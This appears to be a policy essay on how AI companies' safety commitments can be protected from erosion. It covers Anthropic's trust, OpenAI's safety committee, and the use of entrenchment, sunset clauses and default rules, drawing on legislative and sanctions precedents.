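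Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance profit against a stated public purpose, but this adds only a weak constraint. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think the company has wide leeway to judge whether it is serving that purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance the two, so the wider public cannot enforce the requirement.

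### How the trust has used its power

The February 2026 rewrite of the safety policy was the most obvious occasion for the trust to object. The trust gained the right to elect a board majority that month, but it seems to have filled its fourth seat only in April, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan. By then the board had dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Nobody outside the company knows whether the trustees had advised against doing so.

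For most of the first year in which the trust had the right to elect a majority of the board, its directors did not make up a majority. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still vacant in late October. As loops points out, the charter in force before the share sale let the chief executive break ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided any vote that split the board evenly between trust-elected directors and the rest.

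Version 3.2 was the only revision that took effect while the trust had its majority. It let the trust request outside reviews and required its approval of the reviewers. The trust may have used its majority to strengthen oversight, but a single revision is very little evidence, and management may have proposed the change anyway. The long vacancy is more informative, because a trust that expected to need the decisive seat soon would probably have filled it in less than five months.

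### OpenAI's commitments to two attorneys general

In 2025, OpenAI gave outsiders a stronger hold over its governance. It needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its plan to restructure the business, and in return it made commitments to both. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has always controlled the company. Stokel-Walker reports that a memorandum with California preserves the foundation's power to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. It also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

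The committee's power to stop a release is more useful against erosion than the power to replace directors. If OpenAI loosened its Preparedness Framework, the committee could still refuse a release that the new text allowed. It also acts on one model at a time, so it can intervene without a fight over control of the company. But under the framework, the chief executive or a person he designates decides whether a model is safe enough, and the release goes ahead unless the committee stops it.

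OpenAI's directors can't repeal these commitments by themselves, because OpenAI made them to public officials who can go to court to enforce them. This entrenches the committee's authority, but not any particular safety rule. It also depends on the attorneys general, who are both elected. A successor might agree to weaker terms or lose interest in enforcing the existing ones.

The committee may also be too close to the company. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, and the tax law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Delaware's attorney general gave the foundation a year, until October 2026, to have at least two directors who did not serve on both boards. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined that board in September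 2026 and can observe the commercial board but not vote on it.

As far as the public knows, the committee has never halted a release. OpenAI's Astra model reached the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks in 2026. The power to halt releases exists for such cases, but outsiders can't tell how close the committee came to using it. Aprill adds that it is hard to know how well such companies are governed, because the law requires them to disclose so little.

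Under OpenAI's earlier structure, the nonprofit's board had undisputed legal power to fire the chief executive, and in November 2023 it fired Sam Altman. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and four days later Altman was back and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns, had led to the firing, so the episode shows little about how a board would handle a dangerous model. But it does show that employees and investors can defeat a formal power if its holders can't persuade them, which is a reason to doubt any safeguard that depends on a few people being willing to use it once.

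### Adding delay or a one-way rule to a safety framework

A compulsory delay would suit company frameworks better than a limit on repeated proposals, because none of Anthropic's published amendments is known to have failed before it passed. In May 2025, the company narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, which had to meet that standard. If changes that loosen the policy took effect only six months after publication, the narrower standard could not have applied at release, and employees and customers would have had time to object. The company could still tighten the policy immediately, so the delay would not slow its response to a new danger.

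A one-way consent rule would go further by requiring approval from the trust, or OpenAI's committee, for revisions that loosen a commitment but not for those that tighten one. Many revisions do both, as Anthropic's new weapons threshold did, so the trust or committee would have to decide which ones need its approval. If the company decided, it could describe a loosening as a clarification.

Dziuda and Loeper's warning also applies, since managers who know they will need permission to loosen a commitment again may resist tightening it. Economists found a similar effect in Soviet factories. Planners raised a factory's target after a good year, so factory managers held back output to keep the next target low. A developer might likewise avoid an experimental safeguard if adopting it meant keeping it permanently.

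### The cost of preserving mistakes

Entrenchment preserves bad rules as well as good ones. Suppose opponents have a 10% chance of loosening a rule each year, and entrenchment cuts this to 2%. Over ten years, their chance of succeeding falls from 65% to 18%. The same 47-point drop that protects a sound rule makes a mistaken one less likely to be fixed. If losing a sound rule and keeping a mistaken one are equally harmful, entrenchment is worthwhile only when the rule is more likely to be sound than mistaken.

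This overstates the cost if approvers can recognise a mistake, because they will more readily agree to correct it. It understates the cost if the rule is likely to become outdated. AI safety rules are likely to become outdated because they depend on what models can do and how well developers can test them. If Anthropic had entrenched its first policy, it would have had to keep the three-month testing schedule that it later blamed for less thorough tests.

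Entrenching a procedure is safer than entrenching a technical threshold. A duty to get outside review before loosening a rule is unlikely to become outdated as models improve, whereas a list of biology questions may be obsolete by the next release. A strict substantive rule is easier to justify for an irreversible step such as publishing a model's weights.

Fear of being bound can also lead a board to choose a weaker commitment at the outset. Suppose a board wants a rule at 20 on the laxity scale today and thinks it is equally likely to want 20 or 40 next year. If it can amend the rule freely, it will adopt 20. If it must choose once and is disproportionately averse to large errors, it will choose 30. The entrenched rule is then laxer from the start, and outsiders are better off with it only if the flexible rule would probably have been loosened past 30.

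Companies may already write less into their safety frameworks when the law holds them to what they write, as xAI's minimal framework under SB 53 suggests. A legislature can limit this by setting minimum contents that companies can't negotiate down, but when binding itself is voluntary, a company can always promise nothing.

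## Sunset clauses and the choice of default

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it, so it can remove a rule that still has majority support. Entrenchment, by contrast, can keep a rule in place after its supporters have lost their majority. A sunset clause on a safety rule weakens the rule because its defenders must win again to keep it, whereas a sunset clause on an exemption protects the rule because those who want it loosened must win again to keep the exemption.

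### How an expiry date moves the reversion point

Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens when legislators do nothing, which is that a temporary law expires and a permanent one stays in force. The first US Congress argued over this when it debated an expiry date for a law on import duties. Some members thought the date unnecessary, since a later Congress could always repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry replied that the president or a single chamber could block a repeal. Congress adopted the expiry date, which James Madison had supported.

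An expiry date changes which rules an approver will accept. The approver in the agenda-setting example has an ideal point of 30 on the laxity scale. Suppose the current rule expires unless the approver agrees to a new one, and that if it expired, customers and ordinary liability law would hold developers to the equivalent of 60. The approver will accept anything up to 60, which is laxer than it would accept if refusal left a rule at 10 or 25 in place.

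| Rule if the approver refuses | Strictest rule it accepts | Laxest rule it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 25 | 25 | 35 |
| 60, because the old rule expired | 0 | 60 |

When a rule at 25 expires and the default becomes 60, a setter who wants laxity gets 60 by proposing nothing, instead of the 35 it could have got by proposing a change to the existing rule. A setter who wants strictness also gains, because the approver dislikes 60 enough to accept even a rule at 0. An expiry date therefore makes control of the renewal bill much more important.

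An expiring exemption has the opposite effect. Suppose the permanent rule is at 25, and the approver lets the setter loosen it to 50 during a scare about foreign competition. If the change is permanent, the rule stays at 50 after the scare, because the setter has no reason to propose restoring the old limit. If the change is temporary, the rule returns to 25, and the setter can get no more than 35 by asking again.

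The approver compares a renewal with the permanent rule, so it makes no difference here whether the temporary rule was at 50 or 90. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* (Oh, 2015) likewise concludes that renewal in Congress depends on whether certain key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would otherwise apply, not on the temporary policy.

If a temporary rule has a 90% chance of passing each renewal, independently of the others, it has only a 59% chance of surviving five. Repeated renewals therefore make a temporary safety rule less likely to last, but they help safety when exemptions from the rule are what must be renewed.

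### A tax moratorium that became permanent

In October 1998, Congress barred state and local governments from taxing internet access or imposing multiple or discriminatory taxes on online commerce. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016), the moratorium was to last three years. States that already taxed internet access could keep doing so.

The default favoured the states, since they would regain their power to tax if Congress did nothing. Internet companies and their customers needed a new law each time the moratorium was due to expire, and by December 2015 Congress had extended it eight times, according to the Congressional Research Service (2015). In February 2016 the Senate voted 75–20 for a bill that made it permanent, according to The Tax Adviser, and President Obama signed it that month.

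Congress twice missed its own deadline for renewing the moratorium, which lapsed for four weeks in November 2001 and for thirteen months from November 2003. The Tax Adviser (2015) notes, however, that the second renewal applied retroactively. A state considering a new tax during the gap risked having Congress cancel it afterwards, so the lapse was less useful to the states than the law's text implied.

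Renewals also gave the moratorium's supporters a chance to widen it. Some states had begun taxing broadband connections over telephone lines, arguing that these were telecommunications services and not internet access. In 2004, Congress rewrote its definition of internet access to limit such taxes. The permanent law later ended the exemption for states with older taxes, effective mid-2020.

The original case for a short moratorium on internet access taxes was that the internet was new. That argument weakened as the share of households using the internet at home rose from 26% in 1998 to 74% in 2013, but more voters would now notice a tax on their monthly bill. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should End, Not Extend, the Ban on State and Local Taxation* argued that states should be free to decide whether to tax internet access like other services. Letting the moratorium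 end would have given them that freedom, but any legislator who blocked renewal risked blame for a new tax.

Congress also made the later renewals hard to refuse. It put the last temporary extension in a general spending law and the permanent version in a bill on trade enforcement. A member who wanted the moratorium to end would have had to vote against everything else in those bills.

### A weapons ban that Congress let expire

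The federal ban on assault weapons covered certain semiautomatic guns with military features and magazines holding more than ten rounds. The Los Angeles Times' *Standing Up Against Madness* reports that the House first approved it in May 1994 by 216 votes to 214. President Clinton signed it that September with a ten-year limit. With a margin that narrow, a permanent ban might not have passed.

For ten years, the ban stayed in force by default. In March 1996, the House voted 239–173 to repeal it, according to Voteview's *104th Congress > House > Vote 958*. But Clinton would have vetoed the repeal, and The Christian Science Monitor's *House Assault on Weapons Ban* (1996) reports that Senator Dianne Feinstein, who wrote the ban, promised "the mother of all filibusters". The repeal did not pass the Senate.

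In 2004 the federal assault weapons ban was due to expire, so its supporters, rather than its opponents, needed a new law. On March 2, senators voted 52–47 to extend the ban for another ten years, as an amendment to a bill that would have protected gun makers from lawsuits. The Los Angeles Times' *In the End, Even NRA Opposed Bill* reports that the National Rifle Association, the main gun lobby, then withdrew its support for the amended bill, and the bill's own sponsor urged senators to reject it. They did so 90–8. President Bush had said he supported extending the ban, but the House never voted on an extension, and the ban expired on September 13.

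A House majority had therefore failed to end the ban in 1996, and a Senate majority failed to keep it in 2004. The second time, the ban expired by default, so its opponents did not have to persuade anyone to change the law. A year later they also got the protection from lawsuits, in a law that did not extend the ban.

After ten years, it was still unclear whether the ban had worked. Feinstein cited a drop of about two-thirds in the share of banned weapons among guns used in crimes that police asked to have traced. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban* warns that traced guns may not represent the guns criminals use. It also describes a study for the National Institute of Justice suggesting that greater use of guns with large magazines might have offset any benefit. The law had exempted weapons and magazines that people already owned, so even a well-run study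 could not easily have measured the effect of a full ban.

Businesses had meanwhile prepared for the expiry. Feinstein told the Senate that one manufacturer was offering buyers a coupon for a free flash suppressor, which they could legally fit once the ban ended (Congressional Record, 2004). She also promised to "come back and back and back" with a new ban. The House passed one in 2022 by 217 votes to 213 (Missoula Current, *House votes to ban assault weapons in wake of mass shootings*), but it did not become law.

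### Sanctions that returned unless the Security Council acted

Under a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from United Nations sanctions. If Iran broke the agreement, restoring the sanctions in the usual way would have taken a new Security Council resolution, which Russia or China could veto. The Council avoided this with a procedure called snapback. Any participant in the agreement could report a serious breach, and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief.

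Snapback made the veto protect the stricter rule. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto continued relief, whereas under the ordinary procedure one that opposed sanctions could have vetoed their return.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom reported a breach by Iran on August 28, 2025. On September 19, a resolution to continue sanctions relief got 4 votes in favour and 9 against, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin. Both fell short of the nine votes they needed, so no permanent member had to veto them. The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. in New York on September 27, according to Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025).

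The default helped the three European governments because they had to block a resolution instead of passing one. If all nine members that voted against relief had supported new sanctions, they would have had enough votes to adopt them, but Russia or China could have vetoed the resolution.

The procedure was itself due to expire on October 18, 2025, along with the resolution that created it. After that, the Europeans would have needed an ordinary resolution to restore sanctions. They had offered to extend the deadline if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. According to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025), Russia's first draft would also have extended the deadline, but would have stopped the Council from considering the matter in the meantime. The Europeans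 could then not have used snapback during the extension.

An automatic return of sanctions still depends on governments accepting that it happened. China, Iran and Russia called the European notice "null and void", arguing that the three governments that sent it had broken the agreement themselves. In 2020, when the United States tried to trigger snapback two years after leaving the agreement, most of the Council refused to recognise the attempt. Analysts expected Russia and China to obstruct the committee and the experts who would monitor the restored sanctions.

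Reimposing the old sanctions also did not restore the earlier situation. By then, Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium was more than 40 times the agreed limit, and inspectors could not account for several hundred kilograms of its most highly enriched material.

### How often legislatures renew temporary laws

Gersen found no comprehensive study of renewals, and the cases vary widely. Congress made a tax credit for hiring certain workers permanent despite extensive evidence that the credit had little or no effect on hiring. Yet it let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992. In late 2005, Congress gave the USA PATRIOT Act, the counterterrorism law passed after the September 11, 2001 attacks, a three-month extension, then debated it intensely before renewing most of its expiring powers.

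Oh's model helps explain the difference between the tax moratorium and the weapons ban. Few legislators with the power to block renewal wanted states to be free to tax internet access. House leaders in 2004 were content to have no weapons ban. In both cases, the details of the temporary law mattered less than what would replace it.

American states have tested expiry dates most widely on their own agencies. Starting in 1976, about half the states adopted sunset laws, which made agencies justify their existence in periodic reviews. The reviews took a lot of staff time, and the legal scholar Guido Calabresi concluded that they abolished only trivial regulations, which legislators would probably have repealed anyway.

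More recent evidence is more favourable to sunset laws. Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises a 2025 study in which agency reviews were associated with the most consistent economic gains, although the size and durability of these gains differed between states. Expiry dates on regulations helped only where legislators examined the rules seriously and rules lapsed if nobody acted, and were otherwise symbolic. The study measured economic gains, so it cannot show whether the lapsed rules were worth keeping for other reasons.

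### Lobbying and bargaining around an expiry date

Gersen's analysis starts from what a law is worth to an interest group. If it yields a benefit v each year, and the group values each year at δ times the year before, a permanent law is worth

v / (1 − δ)

With a yearly benefit of 10 and a discount factor δ of 0.9, a permanent law is worth 100 today. A three-year law is worth only 10 + 9 + 8.1, or about 27, so a group should offer less for it. But if the group pays 27 every three years, those payments are together worth about 100 today, so legislators don't necessarily collect less overall.

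Lower prices let smaller groups compete. Legislators can also use the threat of a law's expiry to extract support from groups that depend on it. Similarly, the Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes sunset reviews as a bargaining tool that helps legislatures limit governors' influence over state agencies.

An expiry date also concentrates political fights around the deadline. Opponents have little reason to spend money repealing a law in its second year if it will expire in its third. They may not want to wait out a ten-year law, as the 1996 vote on the weapons ban shows. A short-lived safety rule would therefore face fewer attacks between renewals but a larger one at each deadline, and its defenders would have to raise money and organise again every time. A company with permanent lobbyists can do this more easily than a coalition of volunteers.

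Gersen adds that expiry dates give today's majority some control over the next majority's agenda. In 1992, expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of about 56% of congressional committee chairs. But an expiry date can't force a vote, and the House leaders who opposed the weapons ban ignored its deadline.

### The case for expiry dates when knowledge changes fast

Gersen thinks temporary laws should be the usual response to new and poorly understood risks. Frightened voters may demand too much after a disaster, and legislators rarely have good evidence that early. A temporary law lets them act at once and decide again when they know more. Investors in new companies similarly release money in stages. Repeated decisions may also make lobbyists more honest, because legislators can punish a false claim at the next renewal.

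The strength of this case depends on how likely the first decision was to be right. Suppose Congress would never repeal a sound permanent rule, and would repeal a mistaken one only 20% of the time because repeal needs so many people's consent. If the rule were temporary, Congress would let it lapse 90% of the time if it was mistaken, but would renew it only 60% of the time if it was sound. If losing a sound rule is as bad as keeping a mistaken one, a temporary rule is better only when the rule has less than about a 64% chance of being sound.

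In *Lasting legislation*, Kysar (2011) doubts that expiry dates give legislators better information or more flexibility, and thinks they damage the political process. Gersen also concedes that people may behave differently under a law they expect to end. For example, a developer that expects a security requirement to lapse in two years may not build an expensive data centre to meet it. When the requirement came up for renewal, it would then look ineffective partly because it was temporary.

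AI fits Gersen's description of a new risk well, but safety tests become outdated much faster than the duty to test, so the expiry date should apply to the tests. A law could let its list of approved biology tests expire after two years while still requiring developers to show that their models are safe. If nobody agreed on a new list, developers would have to justify their own tests, which is a stricter default than having no duty.

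### Preemption that ends after three years

The June 2026 draft of a federal AI law would have overridden state laws on developing AI models for three years, the same length as the original tax moratorium. An expiry date is much better for the states than permanent preemption, because anyone who wanted to keep state laws suspended after that would have to get Congress to pass another law.

Once preemption lapsed, state attorneys general could enforce any state law still on the books without asking the federal government, and developers who objected would have to persuade a court. This works only if states keep their laws and the staff to enforce them through three years of disuse.

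Roll Call reports that the draft would also have ended the authority of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation after three years. Under the draft, this federal body would have licensed outside auditors and received reports of serious incidents. Supporters of the center and supporters of preemption would have needed a new law at the same time, and supporters of preemption could have refused to vote for keeping the center unless preemption was extended too. Separate expiry dates would reduce that leverage. If preemption ended a year before the center's authority did, Congress could let preemption expire while the center still licensed auditors.

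The obvious danger is repeated renewal, which is how a three-year tax moratorium became permanent. Supporters could put short extensions in spending bills, where few members would risk a government shutdown to stop them. They could also let preemption lapse and then renew it retroactively, which would give developers some reason to ignore state laws during the gap. The original law can't prevent any of this, because a later Congress can amend it.

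The comparison with the tax moratorium may be too pessimistic. Voters had an obvious reason to dislike a tax on internet access, but many want AI regulated. A vote to renew preemption would probably be harder to defend in an election than a vote against a tax.

### Waivers that lapse automatically

A company that can't meet one of its own commitments in time could suspend it for a fixed period instead of rewriting it. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic could have waived its security requirement on insiders for 90 days, and the old text would then have returned automatically. Anthropic amended the requirement instead, so someone had to propose restoring the old text.

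The board would probably enforce the lapse weakly, because it granted the waiver and the company may by then have customers using the model. Anthropic's trust or the safety committee of OpenAI's foundation would be better placed to enforce it, if it had the power to stop a release when a waiver ran out. California could also enforce the lapse if the company included the commitment and its waiver in the framework that state law requires it to publish. A company that carried on under an expired waiver would then be violating its framework, and the attorney general could seek a fine.

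A company could get around the sunset clause by renewing the waiver every 90 days. If each renewal had a 90% chance of approval, the waiver would have a 48% chance of still being in force after two years. Allowing only one renewal would prevent this. The board could then loosen the commitment itself, but that would be an open amendment, which critics could compare with the original promise that the problem was temporary.

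A stronger design could follow the snapback mechanism for UN sanctions on Iran. Either the trust or an outside reviewer could end a waiver by reporting a serious problem, and the strict text would return after 30 days unless both agreed to continue the waiver. The company would need to say in advance who could make such a report and what evidence was enough. Otherwise, it could dispute the return of the strict text, as Russia and China disputed the return of sanctions.

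No waiver should cover a step that its expiry can't reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.

### Reviews with a stricter default

The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to review their frameworks yearly, but the current text stays in force unless the company changes it, so the company loses nothing by leaving it as it is. A framework could instead contain two versions of a commitment, with the stricter one taking effect on the review date unless the board votes to keep the looser one and publishes its reasons.

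If signatories had to file both versions in advance, the EU's AI Office could check which one applied. The auditors that Illinois will require could do the same. They would only have to check whether the board had made a decision before the deadline, without judging whether the decision was wise.

A board could still approve the looser version every year with little thought. Research on state sunset laws suggests that an expiry date does little good without a serious review, so a second approval should require fresh evidence, such as an outside assessment made since the first approval. A company could also make the stricter and looser versions almost identical, which would satisfy the requirement without protecting anyone.

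Making the default as strict as possible would be a mistake if managers control what the board can vote on. If the board's ideal point is 30, managers could get 50 with a default of 10, but only 35 with a default of 25. If the board can write its own amendments, it can choose 30 under either default. The scheduled vote would then matter mainly because directors would have to vote on record to keep the looser rule.
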